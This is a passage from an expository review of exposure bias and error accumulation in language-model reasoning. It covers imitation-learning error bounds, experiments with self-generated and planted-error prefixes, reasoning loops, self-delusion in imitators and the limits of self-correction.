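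A model that writes out its reasoning does something like this rounding at every token. It computes a long list of real numbers, called a hidden vector, uses it to choose a token, and feeds only that token back in. Some newer systems save time by feeding the vector itself back in.

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* explains why this makes exposure bias worse. A wrong token is still one that appeared in training, but a slightly wrong vector can be an entirely new input. The deviation affects the next vector, and so on over tens or hundreds of steps. The paper's remedy is to compute the vectors the model itself would produce and train it on those instead of the ideal ones.

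This extra stage raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 73.8% to 84.2%. Ordinary training on written reasoning reached 83.8%. Part of the gain may come from more training, since the main network also kept learning during the extra stage.

After further training by trial and error, the same model scored 88.2%. Adding random noise half as large as each hidden vector lowered the score to 75.0%, but replacing each vector with that of the nearest token lowered it only to 87.2%. The trained model's vectors apparently stay close to those of real tokens. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar test with a small model on school arithmetic problems. When noise disturbed the hidden vectors, a system that wrote out selected parts of its reasoning, often numbers, held up better than one that reasoned entirely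 in vectors.

The proofs of exponential growth concern control systems whose behavior the imitator doesn't know, so they don't apply directly to hidden vectors. Writing in tokens doesn't remove exposure bias either, because the individual tokens stay familiar but the chain they form may not.

### Errors on the right chain and errors from leaving it

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, separate the harm done by leaving the correct chain from the errors a model would make anyway. They treat a chain as a series of smaller questions. A fixed rule builds each question from the earlier questions and answers, and the model answers it. To work out 7 × 26, for example, the model answers 7 × 2, then 10 × 14, then 7 × 6, and finally 140 + 42. A model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can reach 182 this way without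 having seen a problem like 7 × 26.

The model's expected error is at most the sum of two risks. The oracle-trajectory risk is its error on the last question when all earlier answers are correct. The trajectory-mismatch risk is the difference between its answer to the last question it reaches and its answer to the one it should have reached.

If the model's only mistake is computing 7 × 2 as 15, it adds 150 and 42 and gets 192 instead of 182. It would have added 140 and 42 correctly, so the oracle-trajectory error is 0 and the mismatch accounts for all 10 points of error. If the model instead gets every step right except the last and answers 183, the oracle-trajectory error is 1 and the mismatch is 0.

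The mismatch can be as large as the scoring allows even if every answer is almost exactly right. Suppose a calculation branches on whether a total is at least 500. An answer of 499.9 instead of 500 then leads down the wrong branch. The mismatch can also be this large if the model's answers change sharply after a tiny change in the question, or if the scoring counts a tiny discrepancy as complete failure.

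When there are no such jumps, the size of the mismatch depends on two factors. Let a be the most by which the model's answers can magnify a difference between two questions, and b the most by which the rule can magnify earlier differences when it builds a new question. If a is at least 1 or b is at most 1, the bound on the mismatch after K questions is proportional to

$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots + (ab)^{K-2}$$

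For 101 questions, this sum is about 10 if ab = 0.9, exactly 100 if ab = 1, and about 138,000 if ab = 1.1. If a is below 1 and b is above 1, the mismatch can grow exponentially even when ab is below 1, because the rule may build each question directly on the previous one, bypassing the answers that would have reduced the difference.

The bound is most useful for numerical estimates, where an error can be small. If two lines of a proof can only count as the same or different, a wrong answer to a single possible question can make the bound uninformative. The theory also assumes that the rule for choosing the next question is already available, but a model that imitates human reasoning has to learn that rule too.

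The split still helps decide what to measure. A tester can estimate the oracle-trajectory risk from recorded chains alone, by supplying every step but the last. To estimate the trajectory-mismatch risk, the tester must let the model write its own chain and compare its final answer with the one it gives after the correct steps.

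## Do language models write worse after their own text than after human text?

*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared a language model's continuations of its own prose with its continuations of human prose and found almost no difference. Many training methods proposed to cure exposure bias had struggled to beat ordinary training, so the researchers questioned whether the problem was serious.

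### Switching the prefix

He and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles, gave it the first 20 tokens of a new article followed by a prefix of up to 100 more, and had it continue the text. The prefix was the article's real continuation, text the model had written itself, real text with its words shuffled, or words picked at random.

The model's samples looked about equally good after human text and after its own. Even after a jumble of words about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, the model wrote an ordinary sentence in which a Wing Commander Marais replaced Headlam in October 1942. After random words, its output still had basic grammar.

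He and colleagues measured the effect with two ratios. EB-M is the quality score of the next 20 tokens the model writes after human text, divided by the score of those it writes after its own text. One such score is BLEU, which counts short word sequences that also occur in real Wikipedia text. EB-C is the distance between the model's next-word probabilities and the correct ones after its own text, divided by the same distance after human text. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for human writing, so for EB-C they used a large model's output in place of human text and trained a smaller model on it. Either ratio is 1 if the source of the prefix makes no difference, and higher if the model does worse after its own text. They compared shuffled and unshuffled text in the same way.

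| Prefix | EB-M (BLEU), 20 tokens | EB-M (BLEU), 100 tokens | EB-C, 20 tokens | EB-C, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own text | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.019 | 1.009 |
| Shuffled human text | 1.059 | 1.112 | 1.885 | 1.926 |

Human raters gave similar scores to continuations of human text and continuations of the model's own text. On a scale from 0 to 5, average quality was 3.61 after 60 tokens of human text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's. Average consistency with the preceding text was 3.93 after human text and 3.80 after the model's, and this gap didn't widen with longer prefixes.

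A shuffled prefix harmed the model's writing less when He and colleagues let the model write for a while before scoring its text. They suggested that this "self-recovery" counteracts exposure bias. An earlier draft, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, concluded that exposure bias "could be an overestimated problem", but they left that phrase out of the final abstract in 2021.

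The draft also gives a reason why the effect might be small. Suppose half of all texts start with A and half with B, and a model starts 90% of its texts with A but predicts badly only after A. Its EB-C is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model usually predicts badly after openings it has rarely seen, and it will rarely write those. This is plausible for single words, but after a hundred words nearly every state is new, so the model can't avoid rare states by sticking to common ones.

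A model can also write badly and still have a ratio near 1. He et al. point out that a model that chose each word independently of the previous ones would pass their test perfectly. In the EB-C experiment, the small model put about 30% of its probability on the wrong words even after the large model's text, so an extra 1% or 2% added little to an already large error.

### Adding up the error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They objected that earlier tests relied on an informal definition of exposure bias, and based their own test on the imitation-learning bounds, which put total error over T steps between Tε and T²ε.

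The error in a state is the average of log(o/p) over the words the expert might write next, where o is the expert's probability for a word and p is the model's. Let ε be the average error per token on human text, and R(l) the total over l tokens when the model continues its own text. If its own text did no harm, R(l) would equal lε. Arora and colleagues report the excess:

$$\text{excess error} = \frac{R(l) - l\varepsilon}{l\varepsilon} \times 100\%$$

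For example, if ε = 0.1, 500 tokens should produce a total error of 50, so a total of 80 would mean an excess of 60%.

The experiment used the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to continue 20,000 openings from Wikipedia until each text reached 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia stood in for the expert. The excess error was 61% when the model always took the most probable token (greedy decoding), and 70% with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one overall. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities gave 39%, and making unlikely tokens somewhat more likely lowered this to 25%.

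Greedy decoding also produced loops. Given a passage about a Confederate ship trapped at Savannah, GPT-2 wrote "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" over and over. About 90% of the four-token sequences in its greedy output were repeats, compared with 3% in human text.

Arora and colleagues call the growth of error nearly quadratic, which seems too strong. If the 61% excess built up evenly over 512 tokens, going from 256 tokens to 512 would multiply the total error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth. The measured total was 1.6 times the best case, lε, so error did accumulate, but far less than the worst-case bound of 512 times lε.

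### Why perplexity misses it

The usual score for a language model is perplexity, which measures how well it predicts human text on average. GPT-2's perplexity of 37.5 on Wikipedia means that it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 37.5 equally likely tokens each time. As in teacher forcing, the model always receives the human author's earlier words, so the test never requires it to continue its own text.

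Perplexity therefore tracks ε but doesn't measure what happens after a mistake. In Arora and colleagues' data, its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token on human text but at only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. These correlations come from one model at different text lengths, so they don't show that improving perplexity would leave accumulation unchanged. But a worst-case bound in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) supports the general point, because it allows a model to predict human text almost perfectly while its uncertainty about its own text drifts further and further from the right level.

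### How both results can hold

Length explains part of the disagreement, since He and colleagues stopped at prefixes of 100 tokens, but it can't explain all of it. If the 39% excess that Arora and colleagues found for random sampling built up evenly, the error at the 100th token would already be about 15% above its level on human text, whereas He and colleagues measured 1% or 2% with EB-C.

The two teams also measured error differently. Suppose the expert gives a word a probability of 50% and the model gives it 0.01%, while they agree on the relative chances of all other words. One of He and colleagues' distances, which can never exceed 1, would be 0.5, while Arora and colleagues' error, which has no upper limit, would be about 3.9. A few such states could raise the average of Arora and colleagues' measure considerably and hardly change the average distance. Both sets of results make sense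 if the damage from exposure bias is mostly rare but severe.

The decoding method matters too. He et al. mainly sampled at random, and got similar results when they restricted sampling to the 40 most probable tokens. They did not report results for greedy decoding, where GPT-2 did especially badly. Greedy text would differ from human text even if the model imitated human writers perfectly, because people don't always choose the most predictable word. Some of the 61% is therefore due to the decoding rule rather than to training on human prefixes.

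The expert is probably the weakest part of Arora and colleagues' experiment. The model standing in for the expert had also learned from ordinary text, so a page of looping sentences about a blockade was unlike what it had learned from, and its probabilities there are a doubtful standard. GPT-2 had also never learned from this model. The measure is better suited to cases where a student does learn from a teacher model, and *DistillLens* (2026) uses it that way.

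The two papers support weaker conclusions than their titles suggest. Over a hundred or so tokens of sampled prose, a model's own text does little harm on average to the quality of what follows, but over several hundred tokens some error does build up. The amount depends heavily on the method for choosing tokens.

### Fluent and wrong

One sample from He and colleagues is about "Angel of Death", a song by the metal band Slayer. The real article places it on the 1986 album *Reign in Blood*. The model's own prefix placed it on a 2004 album called *Blood Rush*. In the continuation, the song was released as a single on 1 June 2005 but entered the British chart on 8 March 2005, twelve weeks earlier. The scores are designed to detect text that would look abnormal in Wikipedia, but each of these sentences would look normal there.

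EB-M compares the continuation with Wikipedia text in general and doesn't measure whether it fits the prefix. A model given shuffled words can therefore score as fully recovered if it ignores them and starts a new sentence. A reasoner usually can't ignore its earlier steps, because its answer depends on them. The ledger imitator's wrong subtotals are as well formed as correct ones, and a proof with a false lemma can continue in fluent mathematical English. Because such errors can leave the prose fluent, a model's ability to return to fluent text is weak evidence that it can recover from a false premise.

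The same weakness affects Arora and colleagues' examples. They judged text from the sampling method with the least excess error to be the most coherent, but that method produced a passage about General Grant's arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish", which never took place.

Prefix-switching also needs more care when answers can be right or wrong. He et al. warn that in translation or dialogue, supplying the start of the reference answer makes the rest easier to guess. Similarly, a model given the first half of a correct mathematical solution has less left to solve, so its better score doesn't come only from avoiding its own mistakes.

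### Newer models

Larger models still become more uncertain as they write. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested models from several families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Each model was given 128 tokens of human text and wrote up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the models' average surprise per token stayed level or fell slightly on human text, but their uncertainty kept rising on their own text. Earlier research had linked that rise to incoherent writing, although uncertainty doesn't measure how many errors a model makes.

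Greater scale barely narrowed the gap for encyclopedia articles and stories. At the rate Cao and colleagues consider typical for such text, making the gap ten times smaller would take ten billion times as much training data. The gap shrank noticeably faster for computer code. They suggest that a model derails after writing something it saw only once in training, and that ordinary language has so many rare words and ideas that more data always brings new ones, while code has fewer.

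Most of these were base models, trained only to predict text. Training them to follow instructions, or making them favor probable tokens, lowered their uncertainty but made them worse at predicting the full variety of human text. In the largest instruction-trained models, uncertainty fell too low. This helps explain why chatbots can write long, coherent answers even though the base models they are built from drift.

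Newer studies count mistakes directly, since coherent answers can still contain them. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), contradictions in stories by models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp increased roughly in proportion to length, which suggests a steady error rate rather than a growing one. The counts become unreliable for much longer stories. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that a model judging a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words overlooks many contradictions, so the reported number grows far more slowly than the text.

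Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for short biographies. About 94.5% of the facts were correct in 100-word versions and 90.5% in 500-word versions. To test whether early errors caused the decline, they put one in the first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and had the model continue. Accuracy over the remaining sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the added error. The decline seemed to come mainly from the model running out of facts it could state reliably. When it wrote 200 words on each of two topics instead of 400 on one, accuracy rose by two to three percentage points.

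Two later studies found more influence from earlier errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of different sizes and found that claims were more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of the two risks rose with model size, from 1.28 to 2.85 overall and from 1.08 to 1.71 among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. However, unsupported claims may cluster because neighboring claims are about the same obscure matter, and the ratio can rise just because larger models make fewer errors after supported claims. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tested the influence more directly by changing how much of a model's earlier answer was correct, which affected the accuracy of what came next. Length also reduced accuracy separately, but that effect soon leveled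 off.

Zhao and colleagues changed only one sentence, and few facts about an actor's career depend on his exact birthday. In a calculation where each line uses the one before it, an early error can cause many more later errors.

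## Does each step stay reliable as a self-generated chain gets longer?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models' steps are as reliable late in a task as at the start. They had models keep a running total, which is about the simplest calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Each model was given a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the total and reported the result.

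The dictionary stayed visible, so the model needed no outside knowledge, and the words specified each next step, so it needed no plan. In the main experiments, it had to give each total without writing out any working.

All but the smallest models got the first total right almost every time. Yet even for the best performer in this experiment, Qwen3-32B (an open model with 32 billion parameters), the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give a 50% chance at turn 15, and the model's first-turn accuracy was well above that.

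One wrong total makes the later ones wrong too, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn against the model's own previous total. If the model had written 112 instead of 121 and the next word was worth 30, an answer of 142 counted as correct. Accuracy on this more lenient measure still fell as the task went on. The simple model of a chain, which assumes the same chance of error at every step, was therefore too optimistic for this task.

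### Planting mistakes in the history

Accuracy might fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contained no errors, any decline since turn 1 had to come from length, and any further decline as the share of wrong answers rose had to come from the errors.

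Both extra length and earlier errors reduced accuracy. Length did less harm to larger models, and three with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and increasing model size did not reduce it.

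They suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A model trained to continue text responds to patterns in its input, including a history full of wrong answers. Larger models are better at finding patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs by AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions). They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. These estimates are rough, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying itself or may just be unable to find an alternative.

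### Models that think before answering

Some Qwen3 models can write out their thinking before each answer. Their developers strengthened this ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. These thinking models did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training on results may have made the models aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. The models also no longer saw their thinking from earlier turns, so they approached each turn more independently. The experiment doesn't show which explanation matters more. Ordinary models prompted to write out their working still got worse as the planted errors increased.

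The models' thinking did not refer back to their earlier answers, which suggests they recalculated the total from scratch. The ledger imitator that adds up all the amounts from the top does the same, so a wrong subtotal can't affect its result. Recalculating works only while the original amounts are still available.

The experiment also planted errors only in earlier answers, so it doesn't show what happens after a mistake in the thinking itself. A separate test required long stretches of thinking by giving models a whole list of words at once and asking for only the final sum. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If its error rate were constant, GPT-5 would have made about one uncorrected mistake in 9,800 additions. A model can therefore write a very long chain reliably when it knows the method and every step is easy.

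Deleting old turns helped models without thinking. Gemma3 12B, a smaller model from Google, stayed reliable for longer when it could see fewer recent turns. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) similarly observes that a model can reason reliably in a short context and then fail in a long one. But deleting turns worked for Gemma3 because the latest total contained everything it needed, and the same method could fail on a proof that needs a lemma from fifty lines earlier.

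Asking models to recheck their previous total before each turn worked less well. It helped Gemma3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. It barely affected the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Removing a mistake from the text can hurt performance if its effects remain elsewhere. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning grid and handed the task to GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5. The new model got 44% of the next few entries right when the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the right value, compared with 50% when the history was accurate. A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the figure to 66%, compared with 51%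 for an uninformative note of the same length. The false history also contained the right value, but it gave the model no reason to go back and correct the grid.

### Newer models and repeated questions

Later models are still vulnerable to their own wrong answers, at least when they are asked the same question again. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems about the shapes and positions of objects. They put a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it earlier, then asked the question again. Accuracy fell by an average of 37%. On programming problems, it fell by 36% after five such turns.

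Three small open models did worse the more often the mistake appeared. Depending on the subject, accuracy dropped by 10% to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24% to 62% after five. On difficult science questions with four options, the seven small models in the study mostly repeated the planted answer. When it had appeared ten times, it accounted for 75% to 99% of their wrong choices. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, it would have accounted for a third.

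Gemini 2.5 Pro thinks before it answers, so thinking doesn't protect a model from every kind of bad history. In Nam and colleagues' experiment, the model can fail by copying an old answer, which may explain much of the harm. Copying can't easily explain why planted errors made the next addition less accurate in the running total, because a copied answer is nearly always wrong for the new turn, even if it was correct earlier.

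### Inherited errors and new ones

A wrong total can make the rest of a calculation wrong without making the model more likely to err at any later step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows this with a task much like the ledger. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, worked through 400 records with its earlier answers still in its context. For each record, it had to give the record's number, add two amounts and say whether the record's code had appeared before.

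The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps, and its error rate in handling the current record stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step. It became less reliable at recognizing repeated codes, with the chance of a first mistake at each step rising from about 0.2% in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. Part of the increase came from the design, because repeats 150 or 300 steps apart could occur only late in a run. But the model also began to report new codes as old ones, which it had hardly ever done earlier.

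Serval then added 10 to the count at one step. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting up from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each later step correctly added 1, so the error didn't cause new ones. When a reminder of the true count preceded every record, the model returned to the true count within two steps. In another experiment, a passage of irrelevant text before each record caused counting errors in all 20 runs, so a model that performs an easy step perfectly in one context can still fail at it when the surrounding text changes.

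Other long calculations also fail mainly because models lose or corrupt a value needed later. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) analyzes a 64-step sum in which 19 steps went wrong because the model failed to supply a needed value, 26 because they built on an earlier wrong result, and none because of a fresh arithmetic error. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed a standard digital fingerprint called MD5 through 196 calculations, each dependent on earlier ones. In every failed run, a single original error spread through the rest. That error was usually putting values in the wrong order, or skipping or repeating a step.

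In Takanami and Pehlevan's mathematical model, when each training problem comes with little context, extra training on the teacher's reasoning can make long chains worse before it makes them stable.

These studies suggest different repairs. Correcting the carried value is enough for Serval's counter, because the model can still add 1. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, correcting only the latest total would leave the earlier mistakes in the model's context, and those mistakes made new ones more likely.

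### Why reasoning goes in circles

Sometimes a model keeps writing without making progress. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small student model trained on the reasoning of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its answers under greedy decoding, while its teacher looped in 4%. The gap was wider on harder problems, with the student looping in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more often than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues looked for the cause in what the student had failed to learn.

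One cause is a retreat to an easy step. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates the problem the other 30%. The student has learned how to restate the problem, but it can't tell which of five possible next steps is right. Ordinary training then leads it to divide the 70% among them:

$$\frac{0.7}{5} = 0.14 < 0.3$$

Restating the problem is now the most probable single step, so under greedy decoding the student restates it, reaches the same choice and restates it again, whereas the teacher would have moved on immediately.

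Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by training a small network to solve simple mazes. One of five paths from a junction led to the goal, and the training examples sometimes went back to the start. With greedy decoding, the network kept returning to the start and reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random.

Such a loop begins in a familiar state, since the teacher often restates a problem once, but the states become less familiar as the loop continues. If the teacher restates the problem 30% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only about six times in a million.

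Loops can also arise when no step is hard. In another version of the maze, the training examples showed random choices among the five paths, with a return to the junction to try again after each wrong choice. The network learned probabilities close to the correct 20% for each path, but it gave some paths slightly higher probabilities than others, and these differences hardly changed when it returned to the junction. With greedy decoding, these small differences led it to visit the same dead end repeatedly. The network reached the goal 44% of the time with greedy decoding and about 99% of the time when its path choices included some randomness.

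The same flaw in what the network had learned showed up each time it reached a similar place. Its second-ranked path also stayed the same from one visit to the next 60% of the time, compared with 20% if the preferences had been unrelated. Self-conditioning could account for a repeated choice, since the network's input included the path it had just taken. But greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked path, so the network wasn't simply repeating an earlier choice.

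Something similar happened when OpenThinker3-1.5B tried to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a false assumption about how the digits add up, reached a contradiction and started over. Noticing the contradiction didn't help much, because it then made the same assumption several more times.

More randomness reduced looping but did not teach the network which step was right. In a harder maze, the trained network averaged 67.4 steps even with random choices, while a perfect learner would have averaged 24.6.

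### When the teacher takes over

Pipis and colleagues also tested whether a loop was inescapable or just too hard for the student. In one problem, twelve letters form six pairs at random, and the solver must find the probability that the alphabetically last pair contains G. The student kept explaining that each pair was in alphabetical order. The researchers cut off the student's text just before the final loop and had both models continue from there with greedy decoding, five times each.

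The student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. The teacher's five attempts produced two different solutions, one correct and one that missed a case. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model with some randomness and had GPT-5 check each for an idea that would help solve the problem. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and in 1 of the student's 50.

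In terms of the imitation-learning bounds, this state was recoverable, because the teacher could still solve the problem after the student's rambling, even though it would have been unlikely to write that passage itself. This is encouraging for methods that have an expert continue a student's work, but it comes from one problem, and the passage was mostly repetitive rather than false. A false statement that the teacher treated as true might have been harder to recover from.

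Once a loop starts, repetition can strengthen it. Pipis and colleagues added endless loops to the maze training data, at a rate of about one example in 1,000. These examples hardly affected the network at the beginning of a maze. But after the network had returned to the start several times, the probability that it would do so again rose toward 100%.

An ideal predictor would react similarly. If ordinary examples go back 30% of the time and looping examples always do, each return is 3.3 times as likely in a looping example. Six returns raise the odds that an example is a looping one from about 1 in 1,000 to better than even. That conclusion is sensible for someone reading an unfamiliar example, but it is a mistake if the predictor produced the six returns itself.

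### A mistake as evidence about the author

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this mistake in general terms and calls it a self-delusion. A model that predicts an expert's actions can learn from them what the expert knows. If the model then chooses an action itself and treats it as the expert's, it draws the same conclusion about what the expert knows, but without any basis.

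In one of their examples, a player faces five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which lever is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator has learned these probabilities but doesn't know which lever is best, so at first it has a 20% chance of pulling each one.

Suppose the imitator randomly pulls lever 3. If the expert had pulled it, that would be good evidence for lever 3 and would raise its probability from 20% to 60%. The imitator's random choice is no evidence, but a model that predicts from the whole sequence treats the two pulls the same way and also raises the probability to 60%.

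The lever then fails to pay. This is real evidence against it, because the best lever fails 25% of the time and any other fails 75% of the time. The correct probability that lever 3 is best falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.75} \approx 0.08$$

A model that started this calculation from 60% instead of 20% gets

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.75} \approx 0.33$$

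The imitator now rates lever 3 higher than it did before pulling it, although the only real evidence counts against that lever. The probability that it will choose lever 3 again is about 27%, when it should be 14%. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs, and an imitator of this kind settled on the wrong lever in two of them. When it learned only from the payouts and didn't treat its own choices as evidence, it found the best lever in all three.

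The same reasoning can apply to mistakes in written work. Suppose that 90% of the clerks in an archive get 1% of their lines wrong and the other 10% get 20% wrong, so the average error rate is 2.9%. If the first line of a new sheet is wrong, there is a 69% chance that one of the careless clerks wrote it, and the chance that the second line is also wrong rises to 14%. If both are wrong, the chance of an error in the third is nearly 20%. An imitator that has learned the archive perfectly will reproduce these probabilities, so it will make more errors after its own mistakes, even if it could have written every line correctly.

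This alone doesn't make the imitator worse than the clerks. It makes more mistakes after a wrong line and slightly fewer after a correct one, so its average stays at 2.9%, as it would for any perfect copy of the archive. It does worse than the clerks when it also makes mistakes that they didn't make. Suppose weak arithmetic raises its error rate on the first line to 10%. It then imitates careless clerks too often, and its error rate on the second line rises to about 3.7%, before counting further arithmetic mistakes.

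Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning in similar terms, as a drift toward a personality that makes errors. Their planted-error experiment fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that the models form anything like a guess about an author. A model might instead continue the pattern of wrong answers directly. Either way, it makes sense that training on success seems to help, because it pushes the model toward correct answers whoever appears to have written the earlier lines.

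More training examples of the same kind wouldn't necessarily remove a self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues show that in cases like the levers, it remains even if the imitator has unlimited data and predicts the expert perfectly. Self-delusion matters less when the question already contains everything the expert knew. A ledger shows all its amounts, so an imitator that always works from them can learn little more from who seems to be filling in the sheet. An imitator trained on a doctor's notes would be more prone to self-delusion if the notes left out what the doctor saw.

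### Are the mistakes limited to a few key tokens?

Long chains look more reliable if a few key tokens carry most of the risk. Arbuzov and colleagues consider several ways the number of key tokens might grow as the text gets longer. The table extends the earlier example (90 key tokens in 1,000, each with a 1% chance of being wrong) to longer texts and shows the chance that the whole text has no errors.

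| Growth in the number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| No further growth | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues draw their evidence from other researchers' work. In one study, a model's ability to predict the key tokens had an absolute correlation of 0.96 with its performance on long-text tasks, while its ability to predict the other 91% of tokens was almost unrelated to performance. This supports separating key tokens from the rest, but it doesn't support any particular row of the table. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on the same benchmark.

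Addition is a clearer case. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examines how models add long numbers and finds that certain difficult carries account for a recognizable type of mistake. Some models behaved as if each of these carries independently had the same chance p of error. The chance of a correct answer with n difficult carries is then $(1-p)^n$, however many other digits there are. With p = 2% and 15 difficult carries, it is 74%. Accuracy still falls exponentially as difficult carries are added, even though one mistake doesn't make the next more likely.

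In the running-total task, by contrast, nearly everything the model writes is a number it has to work out, so there are few easy tokens between the hard ones. The formula behind the table also assumes a constant error rate at the hard tokens, but the planted errors changed that rate. Arbuzov and colleagues expect mistakes to cluster, and suggest that the text after a wrong key token may follow smoothly from the wrong claim. If that also makes an error at the next key token more likely, the table is too optimistic.

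How far a mistake spreads should depend on how much later text relies on it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* tries to make this precise. The paper gives an upper limit on the chance that an output of L tokens stays acceptable:

$$\gamma(L)\,e^{-\varepsilon L}$$

Here ε is a minimum chance, at every token, of an error too large for the task, and γ(L) is a factor of at most 1 that accounts for the added harm from earlier errors. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, the limit is 37% even if earlier errors add no harm. As with LeCun's argument, the limit applies only if such a minimum exists.

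The paper compares code, where most tokens depend mainly on their neighbors, with poetry, where a word can depend on any other through rhyme, tone or theme. It proves that when every token depends at least a little on every other, γ(L) must shrink exponentially. The paper concludes that code is more robust, but the proof doesn't quite establish this. For code, it shows only that γ(L) shrinks no faster than some exponential, which the definition of γ(L) already guarantees for every task, including poetry. Code may well do better in practice, but that depends on constants the theorem doesn't specify.

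Long reasoning doesn't fit neatly into either category. Most lines of a proof follow from the few before them, but a lemma on the first page can support a conclusion on the tenth. The paper found mostly local dependence in school mathematics problems, but its measurements covered only 32 tokens, too few to include such distant links.

The same paper proves that a checker can slow the decline if it finds errors as they occur and restores the text to a correct state. Code can be checked this way at almost every line using syntax and types, but a false lemma may look correct until something contradicts it. The paper's result also assumes that the checker never makes things worse. That may not hold for the Qwen3 models that rechecked their own totals, since they sometimes got the check wrong.

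## Can a reasoner recover after a wrong turn?

The harm a slip does depends on whether the imitator can recover. In the earlier examples, an imitator that slipped on 1% of its steps and never recovered spent about 37 of 100 steps off track. With a 10% chance of recovering at each step, it would spend only about 9% of even a very long chain off track. The recoverability number u describes the case where the expert takes over after a mistake, but here the imitator has to make the repair itself.

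### Polished examples

To imitate recovery, a model needs examples of people noticing a mistake and undoing it, but published reasoning contains few. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that a writer who spots an error in an article deletes the line.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "wait", "hold on" and "however" in training sets of example answers. In five ordinary sets, the median answer contained none, and no more than 5% of answers contained more than one. In a set of chains written by a reasoning model, the median chain contained 170. Those chains are also much longer, which accounts for part of the gap.

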